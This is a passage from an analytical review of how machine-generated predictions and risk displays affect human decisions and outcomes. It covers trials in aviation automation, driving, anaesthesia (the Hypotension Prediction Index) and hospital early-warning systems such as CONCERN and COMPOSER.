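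On four questions that all the groups could answer, such as which resource had last gone down, average scores were 78, 78 and 76 percent. An overall statistical test found a difference among the groups (p = 0.014), but no comparison between individual groups was significant. Scores differed much more on questions about hazards. When asked why the robot's resources had fallen, for example, the first group scored 31 percent and the others 86 and 79 percent. But the first group's display did not show hazards, so Boyce and colleagues left those questions out of the comparison as unfair. The gap shows that people can read a hazard map, but it provides little evidence about whether they understand the robot better.

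Trust changed only slightly. On an 11-question scale, the second group's score rose from 57.2 to 60.7 during the experiment, while the first group's fell from 54.6 to 52.7 and the third group's from 61.5 to 60.1. The pattern was just significant overall (p = 0.045), but again no pair of groups differed significantly, and a second questionnaire about trust in robots showed no such pattern. These results are weak evidence that showing reasons raises trust or that showing projections lowers it.

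A later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with the same kind of robot had different results. Bhaskara reports that people understood the robot better, anticipated its condition better and trusted it more when the display included predicted outcomes. Adding information about uncertainty did not reliably improve awareness or trust over the simpler displays, yet in Mercado's experiment this was the addition that helped people reject wrong advice. The tasks may explain the difference. Mercado's participants had a decision to make and could use a reason for doubt, while Selkowitz's were watching a robot and looking out for targets.

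### Who decides when control changes hands

In all these experiments, the division of work between person and machine was largely fixed. Some newer systems change it during the task, so a display also has to show people which jobs are currently theirs. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues studied this in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025) with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours.

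The pilots did four tasks at once on a computer: keeping a moving circle on target, balancing fuel between tanks, responding to warning lights and retuning a radio when they heard their call sign. Software estimated their workload from the task demands. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the software chose a task to automate. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, the pilot got a task back. The automation performed at about 80 to 85 percent, roughly as well as a beginner.

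Vogl and colleagues had each pilot work for ten minutes in each of four conditions, which combined two displays with two methods of handover. One display had a panel showing the workload estimate, a projection five seconds ahead and the limits that would trigger a change. With the other, pilots saw only a row of switches. Under the voluntary method, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover, and the pilot decided. Under the forced method, the software moved jobs back and forth itself.

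| Average result | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload the pilots reported (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Questions on understanding (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Questions on what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Vogl and colleagues report averages that conflict with their conclusions that the panel increased workload, made multitasking less efficient and weakened pilots' ability to anticipate. Pilots with the panel multitasked more efficiently, anticipated much better and reported nearly the same workload. A mix-up could explain the conflict over multitasking, because the researchers reversed the sign of that measure so that higher values would mean more workload. It cannot explain the conflict over anticipation, because they did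 not reverse those scores. Pilots with the panel did score lower on understanding, mainly when handovers were forced. The researchers recommend hiding the panel by default during demanding phases of flight, but the experiment is poor evidence for doing so until the conflict is resolved.

The case for voluntary handover is stronger. Pilots understood the situation better when they made the handover decision themselves, with or without the panel. One question was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which is easier to remember for pilots who made that choice. But pilots need to know this if the automation fails, and the result fits the broader finding that people lose track when machines choose for them.

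Vogl and colleagues also report that pilots trusted the automation more under voluntary handover, and that the panel had no significant effect on trust. They measured trust partly by how little pilots looked at jobs the software was doing. When handovers were forced, pilots spent 18 percent of their viewing time on the automated fuel task without the panel and 33 percent with it, compared with 12 and 14 percent when handovers were voluntary. Pilots checked the automation more under forced handover, but their questionnaire answers about trust did not differ significantly. They may simply have been trying to find out what had changed.

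### Drivers

Drivers of partly automated cars have the same problem but much less time to respond. At 100 kilometres per hour a car covers 28 metres every second, so a driver who needs three seconds to look up, understand the road and steer has travelled more than 80 metres. *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined studies of partly automated driving and found that drivers were more likely to glance away from the road and do other things while the system was on.

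Studies of displays in automated cars often don't test takeovers. In both driving experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, participants only had to monitor a self-driving vehicle, so neither experiment could measure whether a better display makes people intervene sooner.

An experiment that included a takeover would need to measure drivers' takeover time, gaze and trust separately, because a display could improve one and worsen another. One such display would be a gauge that continuously shows how well a car is driving itself through snow.

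Drivers who see the gauge fall might trust the car less, which would be reasonable if the car really is struggling. They might then watch the road more, but they could also rely on the gauge to alert them, attending to other things while it reads high and getting ready to take over when it drops. In that case, they might take control sooner than drivers without a gauge, even though they had looked away more.

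This way of driving works only if the car's estimate falls before the car fails. If snow covers the lane markings and the display still shows no problem, a driver who has learned to depend on it may be looking at her phone when the car starts to drift.

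## Do displayed predictions lead anaesthetists to treat earlier?

Researchers have tested early intervention more directly in operating theatres than in cars. During major surgery, anaesthetists often place a thin tube in one of the patient's arteries to measure blood pressure continuously, and software can use the shape of the pressure wave to predict when the pressure will fall. In several trials, researchers connected every patient to this software but let the anaesthetist see its predictions for only half of the patients. Patients generally spent less time with low blood pressure when the anaesthetist could see the predictions. However, a much larger trial of the same software found no reduction in kidney injury or other complications.

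### The score and its alarm

The software is the Hypotension Prediction Index, made by Edwards Lifesciences. It gives a score from 0 to 100, updated every 20 seconds, and a higher score means that hypotension (low blood pressure) is more likely. Hypotension is defined here as a mean arterial pressure below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for at least a minute. *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* (Sidiropoulou, Tsoumpa and colleagues, 2022) reports that the developers used machine learning to select 23 features of the pressure wave from more than 2.6 million possible combinations.

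The monitor usually sounds an alarm when the score reaches 85. The anaesthetist can then open a second screen with measurements that point to the likely cause. If too little blood is returning to the heart, the patient may need fluid. If the heart is beating weakly, a drug can strengthen it, and if the blood vessels are too relaxed, a vasopressor can narrow them. This screen helps the anaesthetist choose a treatment, but it does not explain how the software arrived at its score.

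The chance of hypotension at a score of 85 seems to be much lower than 85 percent, although Lai, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension*, describe the score as an 85 percent chance. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, calculated the scores for 91 operations in which clinicians had not seen them. Only 31 percent of alarms continued until the patient became hypotensive, a share called the alarm's positive predictive value. It rose to 56 percent for alarms that lasted 40 seconds, which is when the monitor shows a pop-up. These longer alarms gave an average lead time of 2.6 minutes, and the software missed only about 1 percent of hypotensive episodes.

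### Measuring low pressure

Most of the trials use the same main outcome, the time-weighted average of pressure below 65 mmHg:

time-weighted average = (mmHg below 65 × minutes spent there) / length of the operation in minutes.

Suppose that during a 200-minute operation, a patient's pressure is 60 mmHg for 10 minutes, 55 mmHg for 4 minutes, and at least 65 mmHg the rest of the time. The average depth below 65 mmHg over the whole operation is (5 × 10 + 10 × 4) / 200 = 0.45 mmHg. If earlier treatment prevented the fall to 55 mmHg and halved the time at 60 mmHg, the average would be (5 × 5) / 200 = 0.125 mmHg.

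The measure combines depth and duration, so different patterns can give the same result. Three minutes at 35 mmHg is probably far more dangerous than 18 minutes at 60 mmHg, but both give 0.45. The measure also ignores pressure that is too high, so an anaesthetist who gave every patient far too much vasopressor could score zero.

### Covering the monitor

Covering the monitor's screen for one group of patients allows a fairly well-controlled comparison. The equipment records pressure the same way for all patients, so differences in measurement cannot explain the result. It also records silent alarms, which show when the anaesthetist would have received a warning. But the anaesthetists know which patients have a covered monitor, and they may be more careful with everyone because researchers are measuring blood pressure.

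Wijnberge, Schenk and colleagues describe the design of their Amsterdam trial in *The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery* (2019). They first collected data from 40 patients with covered monitors, without telling the clinicians what they were studying, to check later whether the trial's control group received ordinary care. They then randomised 60 patients to a visible or covered monitor. When the score was visible, they asked anaesthetists to respond to each alarm, preferably within two minutes, and to follow a treatment flowchart. The results in *Effect of a Machine Learning-Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension* (2020) therefore reflect the combined effect of the display and the flowchart. Sidiropoulou and colleagues report that patients were hypotensive for 2.8 percent of the operation in the visible group and 10.3 percent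 in the control group.

*Hypotension Prediction Index software for management of hypotension* (Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan for a trial at two Cleveland Clinic hospitals that recommended treatments but gave anaesthetists more freedom to choose whether and how to respond. The trial included 214 patients and found no difference in hypotension. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.03 to 0.04 mmHg, which rules out a benefit close to the one in Amsterdam.

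Later trials had similar results to the Amsterdam trial. Tsoumpa, Kyttari and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, studied 99 patients in Athens and hid the monitor from the anaesthetists treating the control group. Lai and colleagues studied 60 patients in Taiwan, whose operations typically lasted about eight hours, and covered the predictions with a cloth. In Rome, Frassanito, Giuri and colleagues (2023), in *Hypotension Prediction Index guided Goal Directed therapy and the amount of Hypotension*, studied 60 women having major cancer surgery. The control group in Rome had a different monitor without the score, and its own treatment protocol.

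| Trial | Patients | Median with the score visible (mmHg) | Median in the control group (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 60 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | 214 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Tsoumpa and colleagues | 99 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Frassanito and colleagues | 60 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Lai and colleagues | 60 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

### Why the Cleveland trial found no difference

The Cleveland patients whose anaesthetists saw the score had about as little hypotension as those in Amsterdam, Athens and Rome. The Cleveland trial differed from the others because its control group also had little hypotension. Frassanito and colleagues note that it was half what the researchers had expected, and Tsoumpa and colleagues note that clinicians were told to avoid hypotension in both groups. Comparisons between the hospitals are rough because they treated different patients. Still, the figures suggest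 that attentive anaesthetists can keep hypotension just as low without predictions.

Another explanation is that the Cleveland anaesthetists ignored the alarms. They gave no treatment after more than half of the alarms, whereas those in Athens intervened after 91 percent. When the Cleveland researchers looked only at episodes in which clinicians had intervened, they found 57 percent less hypotension. But the anaesthetists chose when to intervene, so those episodes may have differed in other ways.

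Ignoring half the alarms isn't necessarily a mistake either. If only 31 percent of alarms lead to hypotension, an anaesthetist could ignore more than half of them and still treat every patient who needed it. Appropriate reliance would mean acting on the right alarms, and we can't tell whether anaesthetists did that from the number they acted on. The Athens researchers' reasons for ignoring the other 9 percent include alarm fatigue, treatment that had already begun, and brief falls in blood pressure caused by the surgery.

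The treatment protocols may matter as much as the display. Anaesthetists in the successful trials had firmer instructions than those in Cleveland, and a good protocol might reduce hypotension without any prediction. Two trials compared the score with an existing protocol: the Rome trial and *Hypotension prediction index guided versus conventional goal directed therapy*, which involved lung and oesophageal surgery. Both found less hypotension with the score. In Rome, however, 15 of the 30 patients in the score group had only keyhole surgery, compared with 6 of 30 in the control group. More extensive operations could explain part of the control group's hypotension.

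A pilot trial with three groups separates the effect of the protocol from that of the score more clearly. In *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, patients having major face, mouth or throat surgery had less hypotension with the score and a protocol than with standard care. A conventional protocol without the score made no significant difference. Anaesthetists followed the two protocols about equally often, 71 percent of the time with the score and 64 percent without it. This suggests that the predictions helped reduce hypotension, but a pilot trial can easily miss a real benefit from the conventional protocol.

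The Cleveland researchers also blamed short warnings and a complicated treatment guide. Short warnings alone are unlikely to explain the result, because the trials in Amsterdam, Athens, Rome and Taiwan used the same alarm level of 85.

### How much earlier anaesthetists act

The Taiwanese trial gives the clearest estimate. When the score was visible, anaesthetists gave the first treatment a median of 43 seconds after the alarm, compared with 200 seconds after the silent alarm in the control group. The visible alarm therefore brought treatment forward by about two and a half minutes.

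Anaesthetists in the control group responded just as quickly once the patient's pressure fell below 65, taking a median of 41 seconds. The alarm therefore seems to have helped by alerting anaesthetists earlier, not by making them react faster. Subtracting 41 seconds from 200 gives a rough lead time of 159 seconds, or 2.65 minutes, which is close to the 2.6 minutes that Rellum and colleagues measured in a different hospital.

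A warning of this length leaves little time to spare. If the anaesthetist responds after 43 seconds, the drug has slightly under two minutes to take effect before the pressure falls too low, or about 35 seconds if she takes the full two minutes that the Amsterdam trial allowed.

The trial probably overstates how much time the display saves in ordinary practice. Its protocol called for treatment in the control group only when the pressure fell below 65, but an anaesthetist who saw it dropping from 75 to 68 might normally act before then. The researchers also found the silent alarms by working backwards from episodes of hypotension, so their comparison leaves out silent alarms that were not followed by an episode.

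In Rome, anaesthetists gave the first treatment 60 seconds after an alarm in one group and 190 seconds after hypotension began in the other. These times are measured from different events, so the 130-second difference between them doesn't directly measure the time saved. If the alarms came before hypotension, as intended, the time saved was more than 130 seconds.

Aloziem, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility of Hypotension Prediction Index-Guided Monitoring for Epidural Labor Analgesia*, measured effectiveness mainly by time to treatment. They studied 30 women who had epidurals during labour. One group had continuous monitoring with the index, with the alarm set at 75 instead of 85 to give staff more warning. The other had ordinary arm-cuff readings, every 3 minutes at first and later every 15. By 75 minutes, the estimated probability of having received treatment for low blood pressure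 was 65 percent with the index and 71 percent with the cuff. This difference could easily be chance, and the trial was too small to show whether the index made treatment faster. Patients and nurses gave the new monitoring median scores of at least 4 out of 5 for acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility.

### Treating too much

Anaesthetists who act on every alarm will treat some patients whose pressure would not have fallen. In Athens, patients whose anaesthetists saw the score spent a median of 9 minutes below 65 mmHg, compared with 24 minutes in the control group, but they also spent a median of 24 minutes above 100 mmHg, compared with 11 in the control group. Anaesthetists who saw the score also gave more phenylephrine, a vasopressor, per kilogram of body weight.

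The Rome trial had a similar result. Half the patients in the score group had at least one episode above 110 mmHg, compared with 4 of the 30 in the control group. Nearly everyone in the score group received noradrenaline, another vasopressor, compared with 17 in the control group. Fifteen also received dobutamine, which strengthens the heartbeat, but no one in the control group did. The hospital's usual protocol did not include routine dobutamine, so the difference reflects the new treatment rules as well as the alarms.

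Not every trial found a rise in high blood pressure. According to Tsoumpa and colleagues, the Amsterdam researchers reported no increase in high pressure or vasopressor use. In Taiwan, severe high pressure was no more common with the score, but the researchers counted only pressures above 130 mmHg. Average pressure was about 10 mmHg higher in the Taiwanese score group (87.5 against 77.9), so the display seems to have changed how anaesthetists managed pressure throughout the operation, not only during brief falls.

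Accepting somewhat more high blood pressure may be reasonable if it helps avoid low blood pressure. Tsoumpa and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 18,000 patients in which high blood pressure during surgery was not associated with death within 30 days. However, the analysis was observational and does not show that the additional drugs are harmless.

### Would a simple pressure alarm do as well?

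Critics argue that the score adds little to the blood pressure reading anaesthetists already have. An ordinary monitor can also give some warning before mean pressure reaches 65 mmHg if its alarm is set to sound below, say, 72 mmHg.

Part of the dispute is about how the developers tested the software. Sidiropoulou and colleagues describe a 2022 critique by Enevoldsen and Vistisen, who pointed out that the developers had left out pressures between 65 and 75 mmHg. The software therefore had to distinguish patients about to become hypotensive from patients whose pressure was above 75, which is much easier than deciding whether a patient at 70 will get worse. An alarm that sounded whenever pressure fell below 75 would have produced no false alarms on such data.

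Sidiropoulou and colleagues, some of whom worked on the Athens trial, reply that an earlier study of 255 patients included the missing range. In that study, the score still had a sensitivity and specificity of 86 percent five minutes before hypotension. They also argue that most trials did not find overtreatment, though the Athens trial did.

Rellum and colleagues compared the two kinds of alarm on 448 hypotensive episodes.

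| Alarm | Average lead time (minutes) | Alarms followed by hypotension | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reaches 85 | 2.39 | 30.6% | 1.1% |
| Score stays at 85 or above for 40 seconds | 2.59 | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 70 mmHg | 1.75 | 32.1% | 1.4% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg | 2.23 | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 75 mmHg | 3.52 | 20.5% | 3.0% |

The pop-up alarm gives about 0.8 false alarms for every correct one, compared with 2.7 for an ordinary pressure alarm at 72 mmHg and 3.9 for one at 75 mmHg. Most of this advantage comes from the pop-up's 40-second wait. When the researchers applied the same wait to the 72 mmHg alarm, its positive predictive value rose to 50.2 percent, or about one false alarm for every correct one. It then missed 0.5 percent of episodes and gave the same lead time as the pop-up.

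Rellum and colleagues do not conclude that hospitals should replace the score. Standard monitors do not yet offer the 40-second rule, and no trial has tested whether anaesthetists would respond to such an alarm the way they respond to the score. The researchers found that patients with the same score could have quite different pressures, which suggests that the software uses other information in the pressure wave. The second screen may also help anaesthetists choose a treatment, which a pressure alarm does not do.

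The covered-monitor trials cannot settle this dispute, because they mostly compare an early warning with no early warning. A better test would give one group the score and another a delayed alarm at 72 mmHg, and use the same treatment protocol for both. If the results were similar, hospitals could get the benefit of earlier treatment by adjusting their existing monitors.

### Low pressure and patients' recovery

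Preventing hypotension is useful mainly if it prevents harm, such as damage to the kidneys or heart. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does in 917 patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. In one group, anaesthetists followed a treatment protocol when the index rose above 80. In the other, they used their normal methods without the index, and 46 percent of those patients had another form of advanced heart monitoring.

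Anaesthetists gave drugs to support blood pressure or the heart to 89 percent of patients in the score group and 77 percent in the control group. Within a week of surgery, 6.1 percent of the score group and 7.0 percent of the control group had moderate or severe kidney injury. Overall complications were slightly more common in the score group (31.9 against 29.7 percent), as was death within 30 days (1.1 against 0.9 percent). These differences in outcomes could all easily be due to chance.

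The trial rules out very large benefits but not moderate ones, because the confidence interval for the relative risk of kidney injury runs from 0.54 to 1.49. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10 to 5 percent. A trial would need about 5,900 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of a quarter, from 7 to 5.25 percent.

The researchers did not collect blood pressure readings during surgery or measure how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol, so it is also unclear whether the score failed to reduce hypotension in these hospitals or reduced it without protecting the kidneys.

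A smaller trial points towards the second possibility. As summarised in *Year in Review 2025*, Habicher and colleagues randomised 150 patients having lung surgery and used an alarm level of 70. The score group had fewer and shorter episodes of hypotension, but 5 of 75 patients developed kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 in the control group. These numbers are far too small to show whether the score affects the kidneys. An earlier pilot trial, *Proactive Management of Intraoperative Hypotension Reduces Biomarkers of Organ Injury*, found lower blood levels of some markers of organ damage, but this does not necessarily mean that patients recover better.

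Low blood pressure may also cause less harm than it appears to. *Association of intraoperative hypotension and acute kidney injury in noncardiac surgery patients* links hypotension to kidney injury after allowing for other known risks, but sicker patients may be more prone to both. Randomised trials of blood pressure targets give mixed results, according to *Incidence and risk factors of acute kidney injury after abdominal surgery*. In a trial of 7,006 patients, kidney injury was about as common when clinicians aimed to keep mean pressure at 80 mmHg or above (15.1 percent) as when they aimed for at least 60 (14.4 percent). But in studies totalling 471 patients, setting a target for each patient reduced kidney injury by about a third.

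If individual targets do work better, the score may predict the wrong event for some patients. It predicts a fall below 65 mmHg for everyone, but a patient whose mean pressure is normally 110 could be in danger at 75 while the score is low.

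## Do live risk scores on hospital wards change care and outcomes?

On an ordinary ward, a nurse may check a patient only every few hours, and the doctor who can change the treatment is often elsewhere, so hospitals use early warning systems to give staff hours of notice instead of minutes. These systems often lead staff to treat patients sooner or call for help more, but it is much less certain that they save lives. One large randomised trial found far fewer deaths with such a system, but most of the other good results come from non-randomised studies, and a pooled analysis of smaller randomised trials found no clear benefit.

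### From the patient's record to the bedside

An early warning system calculates a risk score from data in the patient's electronic record, such as blood pressure and test results. Staff see the score as a number, a colour or an alert. Somebody then has to notice it, go to the patient and decide whether to call a doctor or the rapid response team, which comes to the ward in emergencies. The doctor or team may start treatment or move the patient to intensive care.

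Mann, Good and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, divide this process into recognition followed by response. Researchers have worked mostly on recognition. Of the 46 studies that Mann and colleagues reviewed, 37 used only historical records, and just one was a randomised trial. They found that complex models predicted deterioration better than simple scores did, but found no reproducible improvement in patients' outcomes. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, suggest that this is partly because an accurate warning does not help if clinicians already know about the problem, or if nobody is clearly responsible for acting on it.

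Hospitals have organised the response in different ways, as four systems used in the United States illustrate.

| System | Data | Updates | Who gets the warning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Patterns in nurses' record-keeping | Hourly | All nurses and doctors on the unit, as a coloured icon | Staff follow the hospital's usual rules |
| COMPOSER | Vital signs, test results, drugs, other illnesses | Hourly | The emergency nurse who opens the patient's record | The nurse decides whether to tell a doctor |
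| Advance Alert Monitor | The electronic record | Hourly | Nurses working remotely | The remote nurses review the score |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Vital signs, test results, nurses' assessments, age | Every 15 minutes | The rapid response team, at the highest risk level | The team decides how to respond |

CONCERN has the strongest trial result, and it also gives staff the most discretion, because its icon does not interrupt them or require a response.

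### How CONCERN reads nurses' worries

Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs clearly show it, for example because the patient looks paler or seems slightly confused. They then tend to check the patient more often and add comments to the record, but colleagues rarely read these comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* contrasts this with paper charts, on which a nurse could circle a worrying value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front.

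CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) infers a nurse's worry from these habits. Rossetti (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives two examples. A nurse may take a patient's vital signs every two hours when ward policy requires only every six. Or she may withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate, normally about 90, is about 60. The software also checks whether nurses are doing things at unusual times.

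Every hour, CONCERN uses the past 24 hours of records to rate each patient's risk over the next 24 hours as green, yellow or red. The rating appears as an icon in the patient list that staff see when they log in. They can double-click the icon to see which factors produced the score, how the score has changed over up to 72 hours and how the patient compares with others in the hospital.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) report in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* that CONCERN can predict deterioration 42 hours earlier than other leading systems. With that much lead time, it hardly matters if a doctor notices the icon a few hours late. The harder step is deciding what to do for a patient whose blood pressure and temperature still look normal.

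Because the score depends on what nurses do, showing it to them could change it. A nurse who sees a yellow icon may check the patient more often, and those extra checks could keep the icon yellow. The researchers planned to update the model every three months in case nurses' habits changed, but after an interim check at the first site, they kept the same version throughout the trial.

Nurses' habits seem to contain information that clinical measurements miss. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* compared models that predicted cardiac arrest or death 12 hours ahead. It scored them on the F-measure, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of events the model catches. The score was 0.16 with clinical data, 0.19 with data on nurses' habits and 0.25 with both. Even the best score is modest, since a model could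 reach 0.25 by catching a quarter of the events and raising three false alerts for every correct one.

### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti and colleagues randomised 74 hospital units, including 21 intensive care units, at four hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Staff on only 37 of the units saw the icon. All the units had the same rules for calling for help. The trial lasted a year at each of two health systems, between October 2020 and October 2022, and covered 60,893 hospital stays. It excluded patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders.

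| Event | With the display (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Unplanned move to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Cardiopulmonary arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.84 (0.66–1.08) |

A hazard ratio of 0.64 means that at any point in their stay, patients on units with the display were 36 percent less likely to die. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55 percent with the display and 0.95 percent without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

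A 2026 author correction reduced the estimated effect on length of stay. Rossetti and colleagues had reported that stays were 11.2 percent shorter with the display, although their adjusted ratio of 0.914 corresponds to only 8.6 percent. According to Yin and colleagues, the corrected ratio is 0.96 (95 percent confidence interval 0.93 to 0.99), so stays were about 4 percent shorter, or roughly seven hours for a week-long stay. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* still gives the earlier figure of more than half a day. The figures in the table come from the 2024 preprint, before the correction. Yin and colleagues, who accounted for the correction, still describe the risk of death as lower with CONCERN.

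The count of deaths leaves out any death that followed another event in the table. In each group, the four events and the patients discharged alive add up exactly to the total number of stays, so each stay appears only once, under its first event. A patient who developed sepsis, moved to intensive care and died there counts as a case of sepsis, not as a death.

This matters because the display increased moves to intensive care. Some patients who would have died on the ward may have died in intensive care instead, which would lower the death count without saving anyone. That cannot explain the whole difference, since deaths fell by 40 per 10,000 stays and moves to intensive care rose by only 18. But counting the missing deaths could still weaken the result. If a tenth of the patients with sepsis in each group later died, for example, the hazard ratio would move from 0.64 to roughly 0.75.

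The result is also less certain than it would be if the researchers had randomised the 60,893 stays individually instead of by unit. Patients on the same ward share nurses and doctors, so one very good ward can lower many patients' risk at once. Rossetti and colleagues say they allowed for this, yet their interval for deaths is almost the same width as it would be if all 446 deaths were independent. The correction more than doubled the width of the interval for length of stay. If the interval for deaths widened as much, it would run from about 0.4 to 1.0, and chance could plausibly explain the result.

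At the start, the usual-care group also had more intensive care units than the display group (12 versus 9), and its patients had slightly more long-term illness. The analysis adjusted for both differences. Many patients moved between units with and without the display during their stay, which would tend to hide any benefit.

If the benefit is real, the increase in moves to intensive care suggests that it came from staff recognising sick patients earlier and getting them more help. But the trial did not measure how soon anyone responded to a yellow or red icon. The hospitals also introduced the display with training sessions, posters and pocket cards, so the trial tested the icon and the training together.

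### Faster antibiotics for sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics are an important part of treatment, so researchers can check whether an alert leads staff to give them sooner.

Kijpaisalratana and colleagues tested a machine-learning alert in a cluster-randomised trial of 574 patients in a Thai emergency department. The trial randomised groups of patients instead of individuals. With the alert, 68.4 percent of patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with 60.1 percent without it. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, describe the improvement as dramatic. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, review the trial alongside eight other studies of AI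 in live clinical use.

The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. Many patients were probably getting antibiotics close to the one-hour limit, so saving a few minutes moved a noticeable share of them under it. The difference of 8.3 percentage points is also imprecise. If we treat all the patients as independent, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about half a point to 16 points, and accounting for how patients were grouped could make it wider.

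A randomised trial by Tarabichi and colleagues, with 598 emergency patients in the United States, found a larger time saving. Patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Those in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). But the alert also went to a pharmacist, who may have helped get the drugs to the patient. When Yin and colleagues pooled this trial with the Thai one, the average time to antibiotics was 11 percent shorter with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 49 percent shorter to 56 percent longer.

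Better treatment does not always improve survival. Medicom's *Can information technology improve guideline adherence in sepsis care* reports a trial by Leisman and colleagues in which automated alerts made staff more likely to follow the sepsis guidelines (adjusted odds ratio 1.42). Deaths within 28 days, admissions to intensive care and ventilator use did not differ significantly. Many patients stopped antibiotics early or had negative blood cultures, so the alerts may have led staff to treat some patients for sepsis unnecessarily.

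### Why prompt responses look better than they are

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a sepsis alert that asks a clinician to confirm whether the patient has sepsis. Adams and colleagues used it to monitor 590,736 patients at five hospitals, then analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged. Patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays than the rest. According to *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, the median time to the first antibiotic order was also 1.85 hours shorter in the promptly confirmed group.

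This comparison can't show whether the alert itself helped, because the software flagged the patients in both groups. Patients did better when clinicians responded quickly, but there may be other reasons for that. For instance, clinicians can confirm an alert more easily when a patient has a high fever and an obvious infection than when the signs are vague, and patients with vague signs may also be harder to treat.

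An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose the software flags 600 patients with clear signs, 10 percent of whom will die, and 400 with unclear signs, 20 percent of whom will die. Clinicians respond promptly to 80 percent of the clear cases and 30 percent of the unclear ones. Assume that a prompt response does not affect survival.

| | Clear signs | Unclear signs | All patients |
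|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt response | 480 patients, 48 deaths | 120 patients, 24 deaths | 600 patients, 72 deaths (12%) |
| Slow response | 120 patients, 12 deaths | 280 patients, 56 deaths | 400 patients, 68 deaths (17%) |

Mortality is five percentage points lower after a prompt response, even though the response saved nobody. Researchers can adjust for differences between the groups if the records capture them, and Adams and colleagues adjusted for severity of illness. But a record may not show how unclear a patient's signs were, or that the ward was short of staff that night. The comparison can also understate the benefit of a prompt response if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look most likely to die.

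The Cleveland analysis of episodes in which anaesthetists intervened had the same problem. Trials with covered monitors avoid it if they compare every patient the software flagged, whether or not anyone responded.

### Nurses as the link to the doctor

COMPOSER, a sepsis alert at two emergency departments in San Diego, goes to nurses first. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and could easily miss an alert that appears only when somebody opens the patient's record. Nurses open these records more often than doctors do.

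The alert flags the patient as at risk of severe sepsis and lists the main reasons. The nurse can answer that she suspects no infection, that treatment is already under way, or that she will notify a doctor immediately, and she can message the doctor from the same window. The software labels unfamiliar cases as indeterminate, which reduces false alarms. Each nurse got an average of only 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses chose to notify a doctor in about 55 percent of cases and left 5.9 percent of alerts unanswered.

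Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 23 months before the launch of COMPOSER with 1,152 in the five months after it. After the launch, 53.4 percent of patients received the full set of recommended treatments, compared with the 48.4 percent that a statistical model predicted without COMPOSER. Mortality was 9.5 percent, compared with a predicted 11.4 percent. The researchers estimate that 22 more patients survived because of COMPOSER.

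Actual mortality was 10.3 percent before the launch and fell by only 0.8 percentage points. The rest of the estimated 1.9-point reduction, more than half of it, comes from the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. That prediction could be correct, since the model adjusted for the season, Covid infections and how busy the departments were. But mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

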